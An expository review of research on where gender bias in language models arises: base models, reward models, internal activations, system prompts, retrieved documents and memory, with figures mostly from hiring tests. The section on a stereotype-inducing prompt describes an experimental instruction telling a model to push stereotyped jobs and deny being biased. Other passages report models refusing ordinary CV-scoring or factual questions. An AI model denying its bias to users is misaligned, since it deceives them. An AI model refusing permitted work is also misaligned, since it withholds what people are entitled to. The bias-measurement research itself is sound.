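Comparing one model at two stages shows what changed in it, but not whether another base model would have changed the same way. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) designed an experiment to separate the effects of the base model from those of the instruction data. They studied cognitive biases rather than gender bias. One example is preferring a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent mortality rate, although the two are equivalent.

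Researchers started with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction data that developers had used for each model family. They trained each base model on each dataset separately, a method they call cross-tuning. They trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds.

The researchers scored each finished model on 32 biases. They treated the scores as coordinates, so models with similar patterns of bias lay close together. They then grouped the models by base model or by instruction data, and compared the average distances within and between groups.

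| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 |

When models were grouped by base model, those in different groups were about 12 percent further apart than those in the same group, compared with only 4 percent when they were grouped by instruction data. The base model therefore had more influence on the overall pattern, although the groups overlapped considerably.

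On a scale from −1 to 1 for one bias, an excessive preference for guaranteed outcomes, OLMo scored 0.00 and T5 scored 0.09 before instruction tuning. After tuning on their original data, they scored −0.13 and 0.17. Most of the retrained models kept the direction of their base model, even when they had learned from the other model's data. This suggests that a base model can show almost no bias in a test and still influence the direction of its bias after instruction tuning. If gender bias behaves similarly, a gap near zero in the base model wouldn't rule out pre-training as a cause.

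OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as training text, so the base model's effect may not come from the text alone. The researchers used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and may have limited what the instruction data could change. They found the same grouping in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral whose developers had adjusted all the weights, so LoRA probably isn't the whole explanation.

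The same design would work for gender bias if every finished model rated the same paired CVs. A rating gap that varied with the base model would point to pre-training or architecture, and one that varied with the instruction data would point to post-training.

### What reward models prefer

Reward models are a natural place to look for a bias that post-training might add. A developer trains one on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better answer. The reward model gives each answer a score S, and training reduces

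loss = −log σ(S(better answer) − S(worse answer))

where σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer's score rises above the other's. The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly, so the assistant could learn any gender preference that the scores contain.

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put "I am a woman." before one copy of an answer and "I am a man." before another. A reward model they built from Llama 2 and trained on legal advice from Reddit preferred the woman's copy to the man's about 90 percent of the time. It also preferred the man's copy to one without an introduction in 93 percent of cases, so much of the effect may be a preference for any personal introduction. A placebo such as "I am a teacher." would help to measure that preference, but it wouldn't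 explain why the model preferred the woman's copy to the man's.

The preference probably came from the Reddit data. The base models differed in which introduction they preferred before reward training, but they all favoured the woman's after training on the Reddit data. When the researchers retrained the Llama 2 reward model on a version of the data with introductions attached at random, its preference between the woman's and the man's copies fell close to zero. The test texts stayed the same while the training data changed, so this is good evidence that the data can put a gender preference into the weights.

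In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) found that five leading reward models did not all favor the same gender. They gave each model pairs of sentences that differed only in a pronoun, such as "he" or "she". Skywork-8B preferred the male version in 73 percent of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B preferred the female version in 65 percent and InternLM2-7B in 60 percent. The other two had no clear preference.

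These results don't contradict those of Kumar and colleagues, who kept the data the same and varied the base model. The five leading models differ in their data, base models and training methods, so they could easily have learned different preferences. The tests also measure different things, because the introduction gives the gender of the person writing the answer, while the pronoun gives the gender of someone in the sentence.

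Training data can't be the whole explanation, however. The developers of INF-ORM-70B trained it on data derived from Skywork's, yet it doesn't share Skywork-8B's strong preference for male versions. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that the preference largely depends on the individual training run, but testing this would require training the same model several times.

The five models were more consistent on stereotypes. All of them tended to favour sentences that fitted a gender stereotype over sentences that contradicted it, though one model's preference was too small to distinguish from chance. In a wider group of 16 reward models, 12 had a significant preference for the stereotype and none had one for its opposite. A reward model can therefore have no overall preference for "he" or "she" and still favour sentences that fit gender stereotypes.

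A reward model's scores also depend on its context. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in 73 percent of pairs, but this fell to 61 percent when the researchers added an explicit instruction to complete the text.

Neither study used its reward models to train an assistant, so neither shows that these preferences affect hiring ratings. The preferences also had no common direction, which makes it harder to explain why the models in the teaching audit tended to favour women, though those models' developers may have used quite different reward models.

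### Looking for the bias inside the network

Activation patching tests which parts of a network contribute to an answer. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and components called MLPs transform each token's numbers separately. A researcher replaces some activations in one run with those from another and records how the answer changes. The method is a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step.

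Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, applied it to two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They used unfinished sentences such as "The nurse is crying because" and measured bias as the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she", ignoring its sign. They ran each sentence three times. The clean run was normal. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the numbers that represent the words. In the restored run, they kept the noise but returned selected activations to their values from the clean run. They then calculated two effects:

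total effect = bias in the clean run − bias in the corrupted run

indirect effect = bias in the restored run − bias in the corrupted run

Suppose the bias is 0.60 in the clean run, 0.20 in the corrupted run and 0.50 in the restored run. The total effect is 0.40 and the indirect effect is 0.30, so restoring those activations recovers three quarters of the lost bias.

Across 1,000 sentences, the largest indirect effects came from MLPs in the lower layers at the last token of the occupation, and from attention in the upper layers at the end of the sentence. Cai and colleagues suggest that the MLPs produce the gender information at a word such as "nurse" and that attention later carries it to the position where the model predicts a pronoun. They also reduced the bias by editing weights in the lower MLPs, which is more direct evidence than patching that those weights contribute to the bias.

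*Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models* (Prakash and Lee, 2024) found a similar route in newer models. They replaced the MLP activations at a profession such as "doctor" with those from a profession stereotypically linked to the other gender. Doing this in layers 1 to 5 reversed the order of "he" and "she" in 75 percent of sentences for Llama-3-8B, 73 percent for Mistral-7B, and a smaller share for Llama-2-7B.

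The places where patching worked weren't always good places to remove the bias. When Prakash and Lee retrained only the early MLPs of Llama-3-8B on text with the genders swapped, its bias score on the profession sentences fell only from 1.00 to 0.99. Retraining selected attention heads lowered it to 0.65. In Mistral-7B, both approaches worked about equally well.

Yahia and colleagues extended the method by patching between training stages. They used small models from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, each in a base and a post-trained version. They corrupted the words that name the group in a sentence, such as "girl", then replaced activations in the post-trained model with values from its base model. They also patched in the other direction. Activations from the other version restored the preference for stereotypes about as well as the model's own did, so post-training had left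 the internal representation of these stereotypes largely intact.

Comparing two sets of weights on the same sentences gives stronger evidence about training than patching within one model does. But the models in this comparison had only 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and the sentences tested stereotypes, not decisions about people. A chat model also might not use a preserved representation in the same way when it rates a CV.

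The prompt can contribute to a bias even when researchers can find where the network processes it, because everything in the context affects the answer through activations. If a system prompt told a model to assume that nurses are women, patching would still find layers that carried this assumption to the answer. Karvonen and Marks edited activations to reduce a gap that had appeared only after they added realistic hiring details to the prompt.

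In the 2024 experiments, the weights must have supplied the link between "doctor" and "he", because a fragment such as "The doctor said that" contains no other information about gender. The model's preference for "he" shows this without patching, but patching adds information about where the link operates.

A hiring assistant usually reads a system prompt before it reaches an applicant's name. In models of this kind, the activations at a token depend on that token and everything before it, so the activations at the name may already reflect the system prompt. A researcher could test this by running the same CV under two system prompts of equal length and copying the activations at the prompt's tokens from one run to the other. Copying all of them, at every layer, would change the answer in the same way as swapping the prompts, which a company can do without access to the model's internals.

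## What happens to gender bias when only the system prompt changes?

If a company replaces one system prompt (c₁) with another (c₂) and keeps the model and the CVs the same, any change in the gender gap beyond chance comes from the prompt:

effect of the new prompt = G(θ, c₂) − G(θ, c₁)

The weights still determine how strongly and in which direction a model reacts to a prompt. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the request "a human being" produced almost only men in the image generator GPT Image 1.5 and mostly women in Gemini Flash 2.5 Image. Since the prompt was the same, the difference comes from either the systems' weights or hidden instructions that their makers add. We can therefore infer little about a prompt's effect in one model from its effect in another.

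The difference between two gaps also needs its own significance test. Suppose the company finds a gap of 2 points in favour of women under its old prompt and 0.5 points under a new one, each with a standard error of 0.8. The 1.5-point difference has a standard error of √(0.8² + 0.8²), or about 1.1, so it could easily be due to chance, even though only the first gap is significant on its own. Using the same CVs in both runs can make the comparison more precise.

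### Telling the model who the user is

Neumann and colleagues asked whether information about the user has a different effect in the system prompt than in the user's message. They tested six commercial models from 2024, a larger and a smaller one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They described users with 50 labels, such as "Christian", "socialist" and "woman", based mainly on the categories that European data protection law treats as sensitive.

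The experiment had five conditions. One stated the user's identity in the system prompt, and another stated it in the user's message. Two more only hinted at the identity through likes, habits and values, such as liking feminist literature, instead of using the label "female". The default condition gave no information about the user.

Each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, for each kind of user. A separate classifier then scored how negative each description was. For each described group, the researchers subtracted the lowest score across users from the highest, then averaged these ranges over all the groups. If a model's description of centrists scored 0.8 for a socialist user, 0.1 for a centrist user, and somewhere in between for all other users, the range for centrists would be 0.7.

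| Model | Average range with the identity in the system prompt, minus the range with it in the user's message |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.003 |
| GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |

In five of the six models, the descriptions varied more between users when the system prompt stated the identity than when the user's message did, and each company's larger model showed the larger difference. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "maintain the status quo that perpetuates economic inequality". When the user's message gave the same identity, it wrote that centrists value pragmatism over ideological purity. Hints had a weaker effect, with a difference of 0.166 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

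The models also ranked four cases by priority, such as patients waiting for an organ, in each of 40 scenarios. The user's identity was irrelevant to the cases. The researchers compared each ranking with the default one using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four cases make six pairs, so swapping two neighbours gives τ = (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, stating the identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the default than stating it in the user's message. Hints about the identity moved the larger models' rankings further when they were in the user's message.

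### What else changed with the position

The title *Position is Power* attributes these differences to where the information appeared, but the two prompts also gave the model different instructions. The system prompt that stated the identity also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". In the other condition, the user wrote only "I am" followed by the label, and the system prompt called the model a helpful assistant.

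| | Identity stated | Identity stated, with the instruction to stay true to it |
|---|---|---|
| **In the system prompt** | Not tested | Tested |
| **In the user's message** | Tested | Not tested |

The difference of 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could therefore come from the position, the instruction or both. The conditions with hints have the same problem, because their system prompts contained the same instruction.

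Some of the answers suggest that the instruction mattered. When the system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro explained its ranking of transplant patients in an imitation of African American English. In other answers, models wrote as if they had the user's identity, opening with phrases such as "As someone living with a chronic condition". Neumann and colleagues suggest that this raises questions about how models process system prompts. A simpler explanation is that a model may write in the user's voice when told to stay true to the user's identity, wherever that instruction appears. Testing the two missing combinations would show how much the instruction's position matters.

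The main measure is how much the description of a group varies between users, so it also doesn't compare descriptions of women with descriptions of men. It is averaged over all 50 labels, only eight of which concern sex or gender. Because it is a range, it doesn't show the direction of a difference, and it is sensitive to noise. If 50 scores varied at random with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest would typically exceed the lowest by about 0.22. Subtracting one condition from the other removes this effect only if both are equally noisy.

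The researchers could still use the collected answers to measure a gender gap. For each position, they could compare descriptions of women and men written for the same user, or the rankings given to a woman and to a man.

### Giving the model a role

Companies often use the prompt to give the model a role. Keita and colleagues found that salary estimates were higher for men under both recruiter roles they tested. They then ran a smaller test on 300 CVs, using the same descriptive words in the male and female versions of each CV. A man's name, title and pronouns significantly raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior HR expert. This suggests that the senior role weakened their effect, although counting significant results under each role doesn't test the difference between the roles.

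*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tests a larger change of role. When six models acted as recruiters, job advertisements with agentic language lowered women's scores by 0.82 points on a ten-point scale and left men's unchanged. This effect disappeared when the models played male and female job seekers. The paper suggests that models rely more on stereotypes when they judge somebody else. However, the task also changed, because the recruiters rated a candidate while the job seekers rated their own interest in the job.

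The personality assigned to a persona can also affect gender bias. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) had six models write 23,400 short workplace texts, such as lesson plans, mostly as a man or a woman with a particular personality. They scored how close the language was to stereotypes of men or women. Several traits, including manipulativeness and agreeableness, shifted this score more than the persona's gender did.

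Part of that result follows from the measure, which counts words such as "dominates" and "decisive" as male, so a domineering persona will score as more male whatever its gender. The comparison between male and female personas is better evidence about a gender gap. Traits moved the score in the same direction for both but further for men, especially when the traits were manipulative or callous. This would widen the difference between men's and women's texts.

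### A prompt written to produce stereotypes

Hossain and colleagues found a large gap in agentic language under a biased system prompt and almost none under a neutral one. They also tested whether the bias reaches text that people write with the model's help. Both prompts told the model to be friendly and concise. The biased prompt also asked for stereotyped jobs, said that men are suited to leadership and women to supportive roles, and told the model to deny being biased. The neutral prompt forbade bias and stereotyped suggestions.

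The experiment therefore compares two opposite instructions and doesn't show what the model would do without either. A prompt containing only the sentences the two instructions share would provide a baseline.

The model's job suggestions under the neutral prompt show that bias can exist without a gap between men and women. In 67.5 percent of the plans for each gender, the model suggested occupations in which more than 60 percent of workers are men. Hossain and colleagues see this as a default towards male occupations, but the fictional students' experience may also explain it, since one had built an electronic circuit and another had won a programming contest. Under the biased prompt, 93.5 percent of the women and none of the men received suggestions of occupations held mainly by women.

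The researchers then had 123 university students each write a career plan for one of these fictional people. Some worked without AI, and the others had to send the assistant 3 to 15 messages before finishing their plans.

| Students' assistant | Agentic share, plans for men | Agentic share, plans for women | Women minus men | Suggested job fits the gender stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.632 | −0.117 | 45.0% |
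| Neutral prompt | 0.676 | 0.644 | −0.032 | 39.0% |
| Biased prompt | 0.723 | 0.481 | −0.242 | 71.4% |

Changing the assistant's prompt from neutral to biased widened the gap by 0.210 in the students' plans and by 0.324 in plans that the model wrote alone. The prompt's effect on the students' plans was therefore about two thirds as large. The increase of 0.210 is about 3.2 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

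The comparison with students who had no AI is less certain. The gap was 0.125 wider with the biased assistant than without AI, only about 1.7 standard errors, based on the paper's averages and spreads. Hossain and colleagues describe the gap as significantly larger than in both other groups, but their direct comparisons with the no-AI group support narrower claims. With the biased assistant, the plans for women contained significantly less agentic language, and stereotyped job suggestions were more common.

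None of the 42 students with the biased assistant reported anything unusual about its suggestions. On a five-point scale, they rated its influence on their career recommendation at 3.50, slightly lower than the 3.71 from students with the neutral assistant. A company can't rely on staff to notice that a prompt has made an assistant biased.

### Instructions to ignore gender

Companies are more likely to add an instruction against bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tests such an instruction on 60 CVs that the researchers adapted to the standard Japanese format. They had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, score each CV from 1 to 10 for two jobs under twelve women's names and twelve men's names. Without the instruction, women scored 0.162 points higher than men with the same CV.

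The instruction told the models to completely disregard the candidate's name and gender, and not to infer gender from the name. The researchers placed it just before the scoring guidelines in the evaluation prompt, which they don't describe as a system prompt. The instruction reduced the gap by an estimated 0.023 points, with a 95 percent interval from a 0.068 reduction to a 0.021 increase. It clearly didn't remove the gap, but it may have reduced it by up to about two fifths.

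The change in the gap needs its own test, because comparing significance with and without the instruction can mislead. In Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 0.07 standard deviations without the instruction, which was not significant, and 0.13 with it, which was. The two intervals overlap widely, so this is weak evidence that the instruction backfired. In GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, the gap was somewhat smaller with the instruction but still significant.

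Removing the name made the two versions of each CV identical, so the gap almost disappeared. But it also led GPT-4o to refuse 42 percent of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

The study tried only one wording, and other instructions have had different results. Tamkin and colleagues' instructions greatly reduced Claude 2's preferences, while Karvonen and Marks's instruction stopped working when they added realistic hiring details. A company has to test its own instruction with its own model and task.

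A test of a system prompt that tells a model to ignore gender should also compare the model's answer to each text with its answer to the same text without any gender information. If the model follows the instruction, the two answers should be close. A gap of zero between the answers for women and men doesn't guarantee this, because both could have moved by the same amount. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* measures the effect of including race and gender information together. It moved GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 in log-odds, regardless of direction, and Qwen2.5-7B's by 1.34. A shift of 3.85 is enough to raise a probability from 50 to 98 percent.

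### Why a successful instruction doesn't identify the source

Suppose the company adds an instruction to ignore gender and its gap falls from 2 points to zero. The model may have a 2-point gap under most prompts, and the instruction offsets it. Or a sentence in the original prompt, such as a request for "assertive" candidates, may have caused the gap, and the instruction overrides that sentence. The gap would fall to zero in either case, so this result doesn't show which explanation is correct.

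Deleting text from the system prompt is more informative than adding an instruction. If the gap disappears when the company removes the sentence about assertive candidates and adds nothing, that sentence helped to cause the gap. If the gap remains under several plain prompts, the sentence isn't needed to explain it. An added instruction that fails to remove the gap is also weak evidence of the source, because the model may follow that wording badly.

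Some image generators use a language model, guided by a built-in system prompt, to interpret requests such as "a botanist". Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, tried both deleting and replacing this system prompt. They scored gender imbalance in the images from 0 (an even distribution) to 1 (the greatest imbalance).

| System prompt | Gender imbalance, Qwen-Image | Gender imbalance, SANA1.5 |
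|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 0.925 | 0.906 |
| None | 0.917 | 0.916 |
| Fairness instruction written for each request | 0.816 | 0.771 |

Deleting the built-in prompt barely changed the images, but replacing it with a fairness instruction made the genders more balanced. The built-in prompt therefore wasn't the main source of the imbalance. Most of the imbalance probably came from the weights of the language model and the image generator, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't remove biases from the underlying model.

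The researchers nevertheless call system prompts an important pathway for bias, partly because deleting the built-in prompt weakened the gender associations in the language model's representation of the request. However, deleting it had little effect on the gender balance of the finished images.

The type of fairness instruction also mattered. A fixed instruction slightly increased the overall imbalance, which covers age, ethnicity and appearance as well as gender, from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA1.5. In the successful version, the language model identified the stereotypes each request might evoke and then wrote an instruction for that request.

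## What do retrieved documents, stored memory and task details add?

Even when a system prompt is careful, other text given to the model can create or widen a gender gap. A company's hiring assistant may also read retrieved documents, notes from earlier sessions, and a description of the employer. The company can test each of these as it would test the system prompt.

### From a document collection to an answer

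In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a document collection and adds the results to the model's context before the model answers. This can introduce bias if the collection contains more about men than about women, if the search ranks documents about men higher, or if the order of the results gives some of them more influence. Models also differ in how closely they follow the documents.

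Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured the imbalance at each stage. The documents in their collection were Wikipedia introductions to historical figures. They asked 220 questions covering 55 occupations. Each question had two correct answers, a man and a woman. For example, Plato and Susanne Langer were both correct answers to a question asking for a person whose work as a philosopher had impact. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's scores.

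| Stage | Share of men |
|---|---|
| Documents in the collection | 75% |
| Top search results | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B's answers, no documents | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B's answers, one document | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B's answers, five documents | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B's answers, no documents | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B's answers, one document | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B's answers, five documents | 74% |

The search made the collection's imbalance worse, and with one document both models reproduced the imbalance of the search results, partly because the prompt instructed them to choose an answer based on the context. Two other models, Gemma and Mistral, refused to answer 97 and 100 percent of the questions when they had no documents, so their earlier scores near zero don't show that they were balanced. With one document, their refusal rates fell to 14.5 and 0.9 percent.

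The researchers then controlled the gender of the person described at each position in the results. They found that a weighted sum predicted the models' answers well:

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k + L

R is the gender balance of the answers, from −1 (all men) to +1 (all women). E₁ is the balance, on the same scale, of the documents in first position, and w₁ is the influence of that position. L is the preference that remains when every position is balanced.

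In a made-up example with two documents, let w₁ be 0.6, w₂ be 0.2 and L be −0.1. If a man always comes first and a woman second, R is −0.6 + 0.2 − 0.1, or −0.5, which favours men. Reversing the order of the same two documents makes R +0.3, which favours women.

With two documents, the formula predicted the gender balance for untested mixes almost perfectly in all four models (R² of at least 0.987). With five documents, it still worked well for Llama but poorly for Gemma (R² of 0.398), possibly because Gemma refused so many questions. Llama relied more on early documents and Qwen on later ones, so a document order that balances one model's answers may skew those of another.

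Zhao and colleagues used these estimates to choose and order documents so that the predicted balance was close to zero, while keeping the documents as relevant as possible. With two documents, Llama's score moved from −0.80 to +0.02 and Qwen's from −0.76 to −0.02. The models stayed the same, so most of the imbalance had come from the choice of documents. The new selections were somewhat less relevant, partly because the collection contained fewer women.

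### The same models with stereotyped and counter-stereotyped documents

Those biographies contained too many men, but the researchers hadn't chosen them for containing stereotypes. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) tested documents that state stereotypes directly. They took about 22,000 sentences on gender from existing bias datasets, which pair a stereotype, such as "women don't know how to drive", with its reverse, in this case the same claim about men. From these they built three document collections: one of stereotypes, one of reversed stereotypes and one containing both.

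The questions came from BBQ, a bias benchmark. In one example, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say who the secretary was. The text doesn't reveal this, so the right answer is "unknown". The score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of counter-stereotyped ones. Each model answered once without documents and once with ten sentences from each collection. "Inst." marks a version of a model trained to follow instructions.

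| Model | No documents | Stereotyped | Mixed | Counter-stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Llama3-8B | −1.2 | 3.5 | 0.0 | −2.6 |
| Llama3-8B-Inst. | 5.7 | 14.7 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Mistral-Inst. | −2.8 | 6.3 | 0.7 | −10.5 |
| Llm-jp-1.8B | 2.1 | 2.3 | −1.2 | −1.4 |
| Llm-jp-3.7B | 2.6 | 7.7 | −2.5 | −4.8 |
| Llm-jp-13B | 18.0 | 23.0 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
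| Qwen-3B | 28.3 | 39.8 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Qwen-3B-Inst. | 17.4 | 23.9 | 15.2 | 6.4 |
| Qwen-7B | 18.9 | 27.9 | 17.9 | 10.0 |
| Qwen-7B-Inst. | 10.0 | 24.0 | 15.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.8 | 14.0 | 0.6 | −4.5 |
| Qwen-14B-Inst. | −2.4 | 4.6 | −3.1 | −8.4 |
| Qwen-72B | 9.6 | 22.1 | 11.3 | 9.3 |
| Qwen-72B-Inst. | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |

Stereotyped documents raised the score in all 16 models, by 8.4 points on average, and the increase was clearly larger than chance in ten of them. Counter-stereotyped documents raised the score slightly in three models (Qwen-7B-Inst., Qwen-72B-Inst. and o4-mini), although the paper reports that they lowered it in every model.

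Comparing answers with and without documents may mix the effect of the documents' content with the effect of adding any ten sentences about gender. The stereotyped and counter-stereotyped collections contain similar sentences with opposite content, so comparing them better isolates the effect of content. The score was higher with the stereotyped collection in all 16 models, by between 3.7 and 28.0 points, which is good evidence that the documents' content caused the difference.

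The models also differed greatly. Qwen-3B scored higher with counter-stereotyped documents (11.8) than o4-mini did with stereotyped ones (9.7). A company that uses Qwen-3B could therefore gain more from changing the model than from replacing the documents, though replacing the documents would also help.

Stereotyped documents clearly raised the bias score in only three models when the question's text contained the answer. Retrieved text is therefore likely to matter most when the CV or question is missing relevant information.

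The share of stereotyped sentences among the search results didn't fully predict the effect. With the mixed collection, BM25, a keyword search, returned the smallest share of stereotypes (46 percent), but GPT-3.5 had its highest score with it (17.4). Contriever, which searches by meaning, returned 59 percent, and GPT-3.5 scored 9.8. Counting stereotypes in the search results therefore can't replace testing the model's answers.

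A remedy that works without retrieved documents may fail when they are added. One prompting method had the model answer first with the gendered words hidden, then told it to ignore stereotypes. This reduced Qwen-7B-Inst.'s score from 10.0 to 0.7 without documents, but only from 24.0 to 23.0 with stereotyped documents. Summarising the documents neutrally before the model read them reduced the score in all four models tested, though Qwen-7B-Inst. still scored 18.3.

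Retraining the weights of Qwen-7B-Inst. to prefer less biased answers also had a limited effect. The model's score fell to 6.3 without documents and 21.7 with stereotyped ones, so the stereotyped documents added 15.4 points, compared with 14.0 before the retraining. The retraining therefore reduced the model's default bias without making it less sensitive to the documents.

### Ordinary web pages

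*The Other Side of the Coin* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval from Wikipedia and ordinary web pages, which companies are more likely to use than a collection of stereotypes. It asked seven models whether they agreed with stereotyped statements, 173 of them about gender. With web pages retrieved by Contriever, agreement with the gender statements rose from 2 to 67 percent in Llama 3.2 1B and from 12 to 41 percent in Llama 3 8B. Agreement tended to fall in larger models, for example from 50 to 38 percent in GPT-4o mini.

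The pages may not have been biased. A very small model could answer "yes" more often after reading any several long documents. Testing the same models with unrelated pages, and with statements that contradict the stereotypes, would show whether this happens.

Retrieval can also shift results towards women. In *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 8B which of two Wikipedia articles, one from a group about women and one from a group about men, was relevant to a topic. When neither article was relevant, a score on which positive values favour women rose from 0.06 without retrieval to 0.17 with ordinary retrieval and 0.22 with a method that repeatedly searches and rewrites its answer. When both were relevant, the score stayed within 0.03 of zero under every method.

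### Remembered stereotypes and remembered gender

An assistant's memory can bias its answers in two ways. It may contain prejudiced text, such as a user's complaint about women managers, which the model later reads while rating someone else. Or it may accurately record that the user is a woman, and the model may give her different answers because of it. Deleting the prejudiced text would help only with the first problem.

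In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who asked an assistant with long-term memory 100 exam questions. Another model added a prejudiced anecdote to up to 30 percent of the questions, but left the exam question itself unchanged. The gender anecdotes described a woman leader whose emotions caused a disaster, and a man who stayed calm and saved the day.

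After every 20 questions, the researchers had the assistant judge people who differed in only one characteristic. For gender, it estimated where a man, a woman and a non-binary person with the same qualifications would rank on a salary scale from 0 to 100. During these tests, the assistant could read its memory but not add to it.

Some models had a gender gap before the conversation began. DeepSeek-V3.1 placed women 5.1 points below men, Qwen3-Next 4.3, GPT-5-mini 3.8 and Gemini 3 Flash 2.4. Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 3.2 3B placed women about one point above men. The remembered anecdotes can't have caused these differences, because the memory was still empty.

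The researchers tracked the bias over time using the spread (standard deviation) of the group averages. DeepSeek's initial averages were 44.5 for women, 49.6 for men and 47.8 for non-binary people, a spread of 2.1. They then averaged the spreads for nine characteristics, including race, age and gender. After 80 questions at the highest rate of anecdotes, DeepSeek's average spread had grown by 5.65 points with the memory program Mem0, 2.31 with LangMem and 1.72 with Letta. For Claude Haiku 3, the increases were 0.72, 2.43 and 0.23. The effect therefore depended on both the model and the software that stored and retrieved its memories.

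These increases cover all nine characteristics, so they don't show how much the gender gap grew. A wider spread could mean that a model has started to mark women down, or that it overcompensates in their favour. Ma and colleagues report that a general fairness instruction in the system prompt often led models to overcompensate for marginalised groups.

A separate model that checked each retrieved memory and attached a warning to biased ones worked better. With DeepSeek as the checker, this cut DeepSeek's increase under Mem0 from 5.65 to 2.55 points. That suggests the anecdotes caused much of the increase, although the warnings also included instructions on how to correct for them.

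Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested how models respond to a user's remembered gender. They put a user profile in the system prompt as a stand-in for memory, then asked questions whose right answer doesn't depend on the user. Some asked what a person in a short scenario would feel, and others asked for advice on an upsetting situation. With help from human annotators, the researchers removed nine questions of each kind whose answers might reasonably vary between users. The 81 profiles covered every combination of three genders, three age groups, three religious categories and three racial groups.

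Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave worse advice when the profile described a woman than when it described a man (estimated effect −0.102, standard error 0.012). The effect shrank to −0.036 when the model reasoned at length before answering. Qwen3-4B with reasoning (+0.024) and DeepSeek-R1 (+0.018) gave slightly better advice to women, but both results were of borderline statistical significance. The paper describes the outcome both as the probability of a correct answer and as a score from 1 to 4, so the directions of these effects are easier to interpret than their sizes.

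On the questions about feelings, the only significant effect for women was −0.014, in Qwen3-4B without reasoning. Claude's large gap in advice therefore doesn't appear in every task.

Because the profiles contained no prejudiced statements to delete, a company trying to reduce the bias would have to withhold the user's gender when the question doesn't need it, or choose a model whose answers depend less on it.

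Neither study tested whether an assistant writes different notes about women and men. A company could check this by running the same conversation twice, once with a woman and once with a man, and comparing the stored notes. It could then give the model each set of notes, keeping the user's gender fixed, to see whether the differences in the notes affect later answers.

### Company details and a stricter hiring rule

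Karvonen and Marks found the gaps after adding company details to prompts that contained real information technology CVs. Names and pronouns signalled a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The simple version named no company, while the realistic version named Meta as the employer, gave the job's locations and added text from Meta's culture page.

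The table shows differences in interview rates in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers favour women or Black candidates.

| Model | Gender gap, simple | Gender gap, Meta | Race gap, simple | Race gap, Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +2.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | +0.9 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +10.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.2 | +2.0 | +0.5 | +3.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.3 | +6.8 | +1.9 | +11.6 |
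| Claude Sonnet 4 | +1.1 | +4.9 | +1.1 | +8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.7 | +2.6 | +0.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-4o | +3.8 | +6.1 | +1.1 | +6.6 |

The study's headline figure of 12 percent is therefore a race gap in Mistral. The largest gender gap in the table is 6.8 points, also in Mistral. Meta's text barely affected the gender gap in Gemma-2, but in GPT-4o it widened a gap already present in the simple test.

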